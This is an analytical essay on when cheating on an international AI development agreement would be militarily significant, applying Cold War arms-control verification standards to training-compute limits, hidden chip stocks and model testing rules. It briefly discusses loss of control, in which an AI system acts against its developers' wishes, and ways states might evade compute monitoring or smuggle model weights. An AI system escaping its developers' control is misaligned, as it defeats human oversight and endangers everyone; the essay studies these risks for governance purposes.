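# When would cheating on an AI agreement be militarily significant?

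## What is a militarily significant violation?

In arms control agreements, states agree to limit their weapons or the activities that produce them. A militarily significant violation is one large enough that, if unanswered, it would change the strategic balance or deny the other side security. During the Cold War, American officials used this idea to decide how closely they had to monitor the Soviet Union. They could not expect to detect all cheating, but they argued that they only needed to detect the cheating that mattered while they could still respond. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty, because no inspectorate will account for every chip and computation. The Cold War standard is the obvious one to borrow, though the officials who relied on it seldom defined it precisely.

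A country can violate a treaty limit without creating a military danger. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, allowed each side to deploy 1,550 warheads, so deploying even one more was a violation. According to the American government's compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia was close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number of warheads for part of the time. A few extra warheads would break the treaty but would not change the nuclear balance.

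Monitoring is the collection of evidence about what a party does, by satellite, sensor or inspectors, while verification is the judgement, from that evidence, of whether the party complies. Specialists blur the two. Edward Ifft, a former American negotiator, distinguishes them in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) but says he will use them interchangeably. The difference matters because the evidence is incomplete and somebody has to decide what it means. In the 1980s, American satellites counted the canisters and shelters of Soviet SS-20 missiles rather than the missiles themselves, as Dewey (1987) pointed out in *The Verification Issue*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Somebody then had to decide what a given number of shelters meant. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011)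 calls that step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

### The standard Nitze gave the Senate

Most people cite the version of the standard given by Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser and negotiator. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1988 senators wanted to know whether the Soviets could cheat. Nitze told them that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant move beyond the treaty's limits early enough to respond effectively, and so deny the Soviets what they had hoped to gain. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* takes this answer from a later Senate report.

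That sentence holds three tests, of size, of timing and of response.

In *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Belcher (1988) reported for the *Washington Times* that Nitze had testified that no inspection system could guarantee the Soviets had not hidden some missiles in their enormous territory. But Nitze said they could not hide a militarily significant force except at great cost and risk, and with less and less confidence that it would work. The treaty banned flight tests as well as missiles, and an army that cannot test its missiles eventually stops trusting them and will hesitate to plan a war around them. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, made the same distinction before the same committee. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted him as saying that the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but "not … an effective military force". Both men were concerned with a usable force,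 with trained crews and some assurance of reliability. A single hidden missile would violate the treaty without amounting to such a force.

Whether a violation is detected in time depends on what the other side can still do about it. The response window runs from the start of a violation to the last moment at which a response can still deny its benefit, and detection after it closes is little more useful than no detection at all. Monitors have only some probability of catching a given breach, and someone has to choose how high that probability should be. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), considers secret underground nuclear tests. A government focused on catching a test may insist on a 90 per cent chance of doing so, while one focused on deterrence may settle for 30 per cent, on the ground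 that few leaders would gamble at those odds. Krass saw no objective way to choose between them, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and how much a successful or failed attempt would harm each of them.

People often forget to ask whether a country can and will respond to a violation. In the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts expected the United States to do nothing even if its satellites caught the Soviets cheating, because it would lack either the military means or the political will. In 2014, Ifft still thought responses had been "probably the weakest aspect" of verification, with North Korea, Iraq and Iran in mind.

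A country can also have a good response ready before anybody cheats. When the Senate considered New START in 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating under the treaty. Some of his reasons, printed in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, concerned inspections. The others were that American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had, and that the United States could quickly put more bombers and submarines on alert and load extra warheads onto its missiles. On this reasoning, the tests of size and response are connected, because a breach has to be bigger to be militarily significant when the victim is better prepared.

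The treaty limit is different from the significance level, which is the size at which a violation would matter strategically, and from the detection floor, which is the smallest violation that monitors can be expected to find. Suppose a treaty permits 1,500 warheads, monitors would probably notice 100 extra, and nothing strategic changes until there are 400 extra. A country could then violate the treaty by hiding 60 extra warheads without being noticed, but the treaty would still be effectively verifiable in Nitze's sense, as long as monitors found a violation of 100 in time to respond. If the detection floor were above the significance level, a violation could matter strategically before monitors could be expected to find it.

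Those numbers had to be invented because governments rarely published real ones. When the Senate approved the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1992, it required the president to list Soviet violations of five arms agreements beside Soviet acts of compliance, and to compare the military significance of the two. The executive branch answered in March 1993 with eleven pages on violations and little more than one page of net assessment, and it dropped the words "military significance" from the title. The net judgement on the INF Treaty was a single sentence, which said that the treaty's achievements had on balance strengthened Western security. Hafemeister called this poor scholarship. He was not a neutral reader, since he had worked for the committee that asked for the report, but the page counts don't depend on his judgement.

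### Fifty warheads beside ten thousand, and beside three hundred

The same violation adds proportionally more to a small permitted arsenal than to a large one. A hidden stock of 50 nuclear warheads adds half of one per cent to a permitted arsenal of 10,000, but nearly 17 per cent to one of 300.

Analysts need more than percentages to judge whether the 50 extra warheads matter, so they use an exchange model, which simulates a first strike and counts what the victim has left. The Senate committee ran one for the START treaty, with and without violations. In a simple version, suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile silo, so 50 extra warheads threaten 25 more silos. That would be 2.5 per cent of a rival's silos if it had 1,000, and a quarter if it had 100.

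Now suppose that the smaller rival has one warhead in each of its 100 silos and another 200 on submarines at sea, where the attacker cannot find them. Even if every silo is destroyed, it can still retaliate with 200 warheads. The attacker's 50 hidden warheads let it destroy more silos, but they probably don't change anyone's decision to start a war. This was Gates's argument about New START. It holds only while the victim has a sizeable force that would survive an attack. If the agreement allowed only 20 warheads, the hidden 50 would outnumber the victim's entire legal arsenal, and if it allowed none, the cheater would be the only one of the two with nuclear weapons.

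The significance of a violation rises as permitted numbers fall, but not steadily. It can stay low through a long series of cuts and then rise steeply once few forces would survive an attack. In 2010 the U.S. Senate committee endorsed Gates's letter but also wrote that the strategic implications of a Russian breakout might grow as the two arsenals shrank. (A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits, meant to gain an advantage before others can respond.) Ifft expected that the world would learn how good verification has to be only as it approached very low numbers. He added that nobody could ever certify with complete confidence that no illegal warheads remained anywhere.

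A lower limit does not by itmake smaller violations detectable. SIPRI's chapter discusses a proposal to stop the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium from which nuclear weapons are made. The proposal's backers considered such a ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production greater than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Secret production of about one per cent a year could therefore go undetected, which in 1985 was roughly one tonne of weapon-grade plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. That was a small addition to the stockpiles of the time, but if they had shrunk to a tenth of their size, the same amount would have added 10 per cent a year.

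One per cent of the American stockpile was still enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Krass noted that a cheat would also have to build the weapons, find missiles to carry them and fit them into its war plans, all in secret, but he doubted that these qualifications would carry much weight in a public debate. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, agreed, saying that a president who accepted verification that could miss that many illicit bombs a year would quite likely make the front page of the *New York Times*. Brown's point was about politics, but the newspaper's readers may have been right to be alarmed, since 1,000 bombs can destroy a country however small a share of the stockpile they represent.

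The significance of a violation also depends partly on what the violator can do without it, as the INF Treaty shows. The treaty set its limit at zero, which is the hardest case on paper. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, said that classified estimates allowed for up to 300 Soviet medium-range missiles beyond the 650 that Moscow had declared. Before the treaty, a hidden force of that size would have been less than half as large as the declared one. Afterwards, there would have been no declared force to compare it with. But the Soviets also had long-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover, and Nitze admitted to the senators that Moscow could legally aim these at the same cities in Western Europe. He thought that would be a wasteful use of expensive missiles, but it meant that 300 hidden SS-20s would have given Moscow few targets that it could not already reach. A limit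 of zero also simplifies monitoring, because there are no legal missiles among which to hide illegal ones. Even Dewey, who was critical of the negotiations, acknowledged that it made the monitors' work simpler.

### Krasnoyarsk and the SS-25

Two Soviet breaches from the 1980s show how people applied the idea, and how far they could disagree.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It required large early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar on the border can do little more than detect incoming missiles, while one deep inland can follow the warheads on their way to targets across the country and direct interceptors against them. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 465 miles from the nearest border, which faced out over more than 2,200 miles of Soviet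 land, by Dewey's figures.

Almost nobody in Washington doubted that the radar broke the treaty, but sources disagree about whether the violation was militarily significant. Dewey, writing in 1987 while the dispute was still unresolved, called it one of the two most serious cases of militarily significant Soviet cheating. Hafemeister's summary of the March 1993 presidential report lists the radar as a clear-cut violation without military significance, since it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The U.S. Senate committee of 2010 suspected that the Soviets chose the illegal location simply because a radar in a legal one would have cost more to build and maintain.

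The two judgements can be reconciled. The siting rule was what negotiators call a collateral constraint, a rule meant to make a larger breach easier to see. A single misplaced radar cannot intercept missiles, but a country secretly building a nationwide missile defence would need radars in such places early on. People who thought the Soviets had begun such a project saw the Krasnoyarsk radar as its first step, while others saw only an illegal building. Evidence that has come out since favours the second view, but an analyst in 1987 could not have told from the radar alone which view was right.

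By Dewey's account, American intelligence took about 18 months to notice the radar, because analysts were watching the known test sites and had no reason to look at that part of Siberia. If Hafemeister is right about the radar's military value, the United States lost nothing by the delay, but only because it happened to miss a violation that mattered little militarily.

The SS-25 was a Soviet mobile intercontinental missile. The 1979 SALT II agreement, which the Senate never ratified but both governments said they would respect, allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and the United States counted the SS-25 as the Soviets' second. Dewey ranked it alongside the Krasnoyarsk radar. He argued that mobile missiles are hard to count, that the Soviets had converted SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases that looked much the same from above, and that American analysts could not agree whether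 the new missile carried one warhead or as many as three. Each uncertainty was tolerable alone, but he thought they compounded.

How much a violation matters depends on a prior belief about what nuclear weapons are for. Krass's SIPRI chapter traces much of the American dispute over verification to disagreement on this point. One camp held that the weapons serve to deter their own use. In this view, a country that can retaliate after any attack need not fear a somewhat larger enemy arsenal, and can "tolerate even rather substantial shifts in the strategic balance". One more type of missile was therefore almost irrelevant in a force that already had thousands of warheads. The other camp believed that a visible lead in weapons brings influence in a crisis even if nobody fires anything, so even small advantages and small violations matter. Better evidence about a missile such as the Soviet SS-25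 could not have settled this disagreement.

The second camp also had a strong argument. If only the ability to retaliate matters, then the limits in SALT II did not matter either, since no number it permitted or forbade came close to threatening that ability. A government that calls every breach insignificant should explain why it wanted the limit. The best available answer is that limits have other benefits, such as making forces predictable and saving money, and that a breach can damage these without changing who would win a war. This is a fair answer, but a government that gives it is admitting that military significance is not the only thing worth verifying.

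Unlike these two cases, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, shows the standard failing outright. The U.S. Senate committee called it "another matter" from the radar and missile disputes. Ifft recalls that outsiders learned of the illegal anthrax production because some of the anthrax leaked and killed people who lived nearby.

### Breaches too small to matter

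The main objection to Nitze's standard is that it lets a government cheat gradually. Suppose 400 extra warheads would be significant and a government adds 50 a year. Its rival would not have to respond to any single year's addition, but after eight years the government would have all 400. Dewey also complained that the Soviets had faced almost no political or military consequences for their violations, while Western trade and diplomacy carried on as before. He saw no reason for the Soviets to stop.

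The arithmetical half of this objection can be answered reasonably well by counting the total instead of the yearly increment. Backers of the proposed ban on fissile material did this when they measured secret production over ten years. The Bush administration's Secretary of State, James Baker, effectively conceded the point in the 1992 Senate hearings on START, when he repeated Nitze's definition but added that monitors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This requirement makes monitoring harder, because monitors must find pieces of a violation that may each fall below the detection floor.

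The half about habit is harder to answer. Defenders of the standard reply that it has always left room for a political response to violations that are not militarily significant. The Congressional Research Service lists the possible steps: raising the matter privately or in a commission set up for the purpose, asking for an explanation or a correction, changing one's own forces in protest, and, at the extreme, leaving the treaty. Under the Reagan administration's definition of effective verification, the United States should also be able to find lesser violations that might call for a political response.

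The INF Treaty's record gives the reply some support. The 1993 presidential report listed six kinds of Soviet violation, and Hafemeister found none of them militarily significant. In nearly 200 notified transits, Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers, which the treaty forbade. They changed the practice after the two sides discussed it. Inspectors found two SS-12 missiles at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let Americans X-ray the missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk, but they relented when the Americans modified their procedure. These violations were closer to sloppiness than to a plot, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles over the same few years.

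In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, a type of missile that the INF Treaty banned. Treaty monitoring had not detected them, and the United States learned only from the announcement that there were any in Eastern Europe. The Soviets had passed 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said that they had done so before the treaty took effect. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. The 72 missiles equaled about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles destroyed under the treaty, but 30 per cent of the 239 SS-23s that the Soviets destroyed. When senators asked in 1992 what would follow, the administration said that it would keep pressing for the missiles' destruction but would not delay the benefits of START over the matter. That was a sensible priority with the Warsaw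 Pact gone, but it also fits Dewey's 1987 complaint that Moscow suffered almost no consequences for violations while its other business with the West went on.

Pursuing small breaches can also do serious harm when the measurements are poor, because it can lead to false accusations. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the shock waves, whose strength depends on the rock under the test site. In 1987 the agencies in Washington split three against three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the cap, and Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing that year, says the correction for Soviet geology was much too low, which made legal tests look illegal. Direct measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped to show this,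 and the first Bush administration withdrew the charge in 1990.

*Verification* (Krass 1985), the book that contains the SIPRI chapter, is the fullest treatment of how much verification is enough. It favours military significance as the standard, with reservations. In the preface, Krass reasons that total certainty is unobtainable, so the useful question is what scale of evasion would matter. He contrasted this "substantive" approach with two others. The legalistic school wanted every provision monitored closely, which he expected to create at least as many disputes as it resolved. The school he called metaphysical wanted the Soviets to prove that they were not cheating, which is impossible. His example was a senator who objected to a treaty being described as "adequately" verifiable.

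The case for military criteria is that they produce fewer false alarms and shift less with politics. The first claim seems right, but the second seems too hopeful, since Krass himself had shown that judgments of significance depend on doctrine, and doctrine on politics. In the text SIPRI published, he concluded only that there are "no general answers" to how much verification is enough, and that the parties have to negotiate this for each agreement.

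### Terms for agreements on AI

An agreement on AI would need its own units, and a few terms cover most of what such an agreement might count.

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to answer a question, write software or carry out a longer task is called inference. The same chips can generally do both training and inference, so a hidden stock of chips could train a new model or run many copies of an existing one.

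FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, not the speed at which chips perform them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform on the order of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, though a training run might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s running for 100 days would deliver about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a hundred would need 1,000 days to reach the same total. A cheat with few chips can compensate by training for longer, up to a point, which is why a treaty might limit training compute, chips, or both.

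Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year and that a treaty caps training at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would be out of reach for anyone who obeys the treaty. In a year it would take exactly the permitted amount, and in three years a quarter of it. Nitze told the Senate that a hidden SS-20 missile would lose value with every year its owners could not test it. Hidden chips may wear out, but as long as they run, better methods let their owners do more with them.

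## What would cheating on an AI agreement have to change to be significant?

Nuclear analysts broadly agreed on what a warhead does, so they could argue about whether 50 hidden ones mattered. AI analysts have no equivalent of their models of a nuclear exchange. The parties to an agreement can count chips or training compute, but someone still has to work out what capability a given amount of compute produces, and what advantage that capability gives one country over another. Nobody can do either with much confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, points out that even if inspectors could prove that a developer used fewer than some number of operations, it would take a separate analysis to show that the limit addressed the danger behind it.

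How much cheating matters therefore depends on what the agreement is for. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues imagine a flawless monitoring system that covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware. They argue that how much a rival should worry about the other 20 per cent depends on the political reasons for the agreement. I think nobody can give a more definite answer without specifying the agreement.

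### Warning, halting and testing

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the national security website *War on the Rocks*, describes the most modest agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and accept monitoring of it. The agreement would prohibit undeclared runs above that threshold but would not limit the size of declared ones. Daley offers this as a test case and says a real agreement would also need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

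The agreement is meant to give each country warning of what the other is building. Both can still build what they want, but not by surprise. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the emergency mobilisation that a surprise might provoke would harm them more than concealment would help them. If a large enough lead would be decisive and permanent, the country in front has no reason to give warning.

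A significant violation of this agreement would be an undeclared training run that leaves the other side facing a capability it had no time to prepare for. The offence would be the failure to give notice, since the same model would have been legal if declared. If monitors find the run only after the violator has trained and copied the model, they have provided what Daley calls "information, not a warning". He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be, but he does not suggest how large a breach would have to be.

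*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, restrict research into better algorithms and bring AI chips into monitored facilities, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

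A country that announced its superintelligence project a year ahead would defeat the agreement as thoroughly as one that hid it. Under the proposal's reasoning, a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so a breach by a third country could be as significant as one by the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt globally, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

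The RAND paper covers rules on how developers test and deploy large models. One possible rule would require tests of how much easier each new model makes it to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests revealed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it before deploying the model on a large scale. Other rules would require countries to disclose their models, share access to them or limit military versions. Some would also require a halt, but only for a particular model while its risks remain unmanageable.

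A developer could break a testing rule with a model no larger than anyone else's, by skipping a test or removing a safeguard afterwards. The breach is significant if the test would have revealed something serious. Skipping a test on a harmless model breaks the treaty but changes nothing. The other side cannot tell the two cases apart without the test result.

The amount of tampered hardware that matters also depends on which rule is being broken. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip and enforce or report on agreed rules. A cheater would have to compromise many of these devices to break rules on developing models. A few might be enough to break rules on deployment on a small scale, and one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.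 Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, but they acknowledge that an advanced model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

### The relative and the absolute yardstick

A violation of any of these agreements might let the violator overtake its rival's best model, be first to a decisive capability such as a way to disable the other side's nuclear deterrent, or gain a larger share of usable compute, meaning chips that have the power, networking and staff to do useful work. These outcomes all fall under the relative yardstick, which measures how far a violation moves the violator against its rival. The absolute yardstick is whether the violation produces a capability that is dangerous whoever holds it.

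The relative measures can give conflicting results. A test based on overtaking would miss a leader that cheats to extend its lead. A follower may also overtake a paused leader and still lose the race to the decisive capability, as happens in one run of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). A country's share of compute is easier to estimate because chips are physical objects. It gives some indication of how many copies of a model the country can run, but not of which models it has trained.

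An absolute yardstick needs a definition of "dangerous", and the most explicit one comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Barnett also helped to write the proposal for a halt. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

- it can directly cause catastrophic harm;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that could;
- somebody could modify it so that it could cause such harm;
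- somebody could modify it so that it could help to develop such a system.

This definition is broad. A model that is harmless to its users still qualifies if it can do enough AI research to produce a harmful successor, or if further training could make it able to. Barnett defines the category this broadly because a government that permitted any of these models might lose the ability to stop what came next. But which models qualify depends heavily on the word "substantially". Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that some large technology companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Barnett assumes that existing systems don't meet his definition, but someone with a lower threshold for "substantial" could accept the same facts and disagree.

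The two yardsticks differ most clearly when both sides cheat. If the United States and China have similar total stocks of chips and each hides a fifth of them, the hidden chips roughly cancel out and the balance between the two countries hardly changes. But by the absolute yardstick, each hidden stock may be large enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the total. They therefore object to tracking only newly made chips on the ground that these will soon outnumber the old ones. The absolute amount also mattered for the 1,000 bombs' worth of fissile material that monitors might have missed.

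An agreement for warning mainly needs the relative yardstick, because its parties fear being surprised by each other, while a halt needs the absolute one. Both apply to testing rules. The dangers tested for are mostly absolute, but a government that tests carefully may also fall behind a rival that does not. Baker and colleagues give this fear of falling behind as a reason states would insist on verification.

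### A hidden model six months behind

Suppose two countries each declare a million H100-equivalents. One of them secretly runs another 50,000 and uses them to train a model that matches what its rival's best model could do six months ago. (The numbers are invented.)

The violator has not overtaken anyone or reached a decisive capability first. The rival either had such a capability six months ago or, if neither country has one yet, is still closer to it. The violator's share of the two countries' compute has risen from 50 per cent to about 51. On all three relative measures, this looks like a minor breach, comparable to the few extra warheads that Russia may have deployed under New START.

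Suppose a violator is six months behind its rival when its secret programme is discovered. If it would have been 18 months behind without cheating, the programme has gained it a year, which is a large change even though the rival is still ahead. The rival's six-month lead also counts for much less if the rival has paused, because the violator will eventually overtake it by continuing to work. A comparison of the two should therefore consider how far and how fast the violator is moving, as well as where it stands when the cheating is discovered.

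Now suppose that the rival's model of six months ago could already help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The rival discovered this in testing, put filters on the model and guarded the weights. The violator has a model with the same ability, but could not send it to outside testers because it was secret, and may have skipped the safeguards to save time. By the absolute yardstick this is a serious breach, even though the violator's model is behind the rival's and the hidden chips barely changed the balance. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so 50,000 could plausibly be enough. Once trained, the model can run on a cluster of only a few chips.

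The result depends on the rival having already crossed the danger line. If a halt works, both countries stay below that line, and a model six months behind the best permitted one should be below it too. The case is therefore most troubling under a warning or testing agreement, which can allow dangerous models to exist under guard. Monitors who wanted only to prevent surprise might reasonably give the hidden programme a low priority, since the other side already has a better model, but for monitors enforcing safety tests, the programme is what the tests are meant to prevent.

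The value of a lead in AI depends on the particular danger, so one figure for "months behind" cannot settle whether a violation is significant. Those who prefer the relative yardstick can argue that the country with the better model can use it for defence, finding and repairing weaknesses in its software before anyone using the older model finds them. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may take far fewer resources than any defence against them. Even where defence wins in the end, models may be able to carry out attacks before the repairs are finished. Six months might be long enough to repair important software, but it is hard to believe that it would be long enough to protect a population from a new pathogen.

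The choice between a relative and an absolute measure also affects which models monitors have to watch. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, verification will likely be much easier if only the most capable systems are of concern. Monitors can concentrate on those systems if the only worry is being overtaken, but guarding against absolute danger requires them to keep watching models that are no longer the most capable.

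### When the violator is in danger too

Nitze's standard assumed that a violator stood to gain something that a timely response could deny it. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, does not fit this pattern because the violator would gain nothing and its own people would be harmed along with everyone else. The closest Cold War parallel is probably the Soviet anthrax leak.

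A government may need a treaty to keep it from endangering itself, because it may not believe that it is in danger. Barnett expects people to disagree about how risky a given model is, and he thinks the temptation to cheat may be especially strong with models that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious. A government that doubts the danger sees an advantage in cheating, and a threat to take that advantage away can still deter it. Gan's model includes both the advantage and the danger, since each government values strategic control but may lose everything in a shared catastrophe.

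But if deterrence fails, the response test is harder to meet than it was for missiles. The Soviet Union could destroy 1,846 missiles while Americans watched, but nobody knows how to prove that a country has deleted a model. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and that developers routinely make many copies during training. Even a government that deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rival. A response after training has to deal with a model that may still exist somewhere, so a monitor who cares about the absolute yardstick needs to catch the violation earlier.

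The victim also has fewer other defenses. The submarines that reassured Gates about New START deterred by threatening a government that wanted to survive, so they would not deter an AI system that no government controlled. Baker and colleagues write that a country that complies alone may face the same hazards from other countries' systems as before, while having weakened its own AI industry.

It seems better to keep the term "militarily significant" and read "militarily" broadly than to invent a new term that leaves out ordinary military harms. The definition also covers a breach that denies the other side security, which loss of control would do. The word "militarily" is awkward because it draws attention to what the violator could do to its rival with the new model, when the worse possibility may be that the violator cannot control the model at all. But some of the feared harms are military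 in the ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues include among them AI capabilities that could undermine deterrence and tempt a country to strike first.

### A danger line that nobody can see

Barnett's main objection is that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, which is a more serious problem than any dispute over wording. Nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, exactly what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Nuclear planners also faced large uncertainties, but they could estimate what 400 extra warheads could destroy without building them.

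If he is right, governments cannot simply borrow the Cold War method, because it starts from a significance level and nobody has one for AI, at least on the absolute yardstick. The relative yardstick is somewhat easier to use, since a government knows how good its own models are, although it has to guess at what its rival is hiding.

Barnett's remedy is to act early and leave a margin. Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to training in their proposal for a halt. Because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, they set the limit low enough that several models already in use in 2025 had exceeded it. This leaves a deliberate gap between the treaty limit and the unknown, higher level at which a violation would be significant. The gap also means that monitors can miss some violations without disaster, such as a run at twice the limit if danger begins at ten times the limit.

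The best argument for a margin is that governments can relax a limit that turns out to be too strict, but they cannot untrain a model trained under one that was too loose. Barnett adds that his recommendations would impose only "relatively small costs today". That is believable for some of them, such as research into monitoring devices and talks between Washington and Beijing. Others would be more of a burden, such as steering small buyers away from owning AI chips and towards renting them through the cloud, and requiring new chips to report their location in order to work. He also raises the possibility of permanent inspectors at AI companies. All these measures are preparation, and Barnett himself says they do not amount to a halt, so his claim does not cover the burden of living under a conservative limit.

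The agreement's drawbacks are much larger, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge them. It would forgo beneficial AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Inspections might leak secrets. An authoritarian government could use some of its mechanisms, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to chips, and any cluster worth more than about half a million dollars at 2025 prices would have to be in a monitored facility. Researchers would give interviews about their work. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

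Whether this trade-off is reasonable depends largely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million will mostly see the medical advances lost and the many inspectors required. Not knowing where the danger begins is a reason to have some margin, but it doesn't settle how wide the margin should be, because the same ignorance could justify cutting any limit in half, and then in half again. Scher and colleagues allow for changing the limits later, and they suggest conditions for ending the halt, including years of demonstrated success at making AI systems safe. A government would also want to know what weaker evidence would let it raise the limit.

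Another drawback of a wide margin is that it makes most violations harmless, which brings back Dewey's complaint about cheating that goes unpunished. Both sides could at least see that a few extra warheads changed little, but a country that finds its rival training at twice the AI limit cannot be sure that little has changed. It has to either respond as though the violation might matter or admit that it never took the margin seriously.

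The drawbacks of a lower line also depend on the agreement. Under Daley's arrangement, it would bring more runs under monitoring without forbidding any, but he warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which facilities do national security work. Under testing rules, a lower line would mean more tests and some delay. Under a halt, it would rule out models that people would have used. A lower line is therefore easiest to defend in an agreement meant to give warning and hardest to defend in a halt, although people who want a halt have the strongest reason to ask for a lower line.

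## How large would a secret training run have to be?

People who want to limit training compute disagree by a factor of a thousand about where to set the limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large runs. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan for avoiding human extinction, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) put the prohibition much higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only these four named a limit. The rest concentrated on monitoring methods.

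| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Licence above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Licence above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

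The 10<sup>25</sup> in the second row is less firm than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it in their discussion of thresholds as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and they write that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. The table's reading has some authority because Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, but the earlier passage reads more like an example than a ban.

### Where the numbers come from

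The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP threshold in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The institute would rather limit what models can do, but developers can measure that only after training, whereas they can estimate compute beforehand.

It is hard to predict how dangerous a model will be from the compute used to train it. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate training compute to how well a model will guess the next piece of unseen text. But nobody knows what score would mean that a model could automate AI research, for example. The laws also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. The institute therefore can't calculate how much compute would be dangerous. It admits that its agreement would be "taking a gamble" that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too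 little to train a superintelligence.

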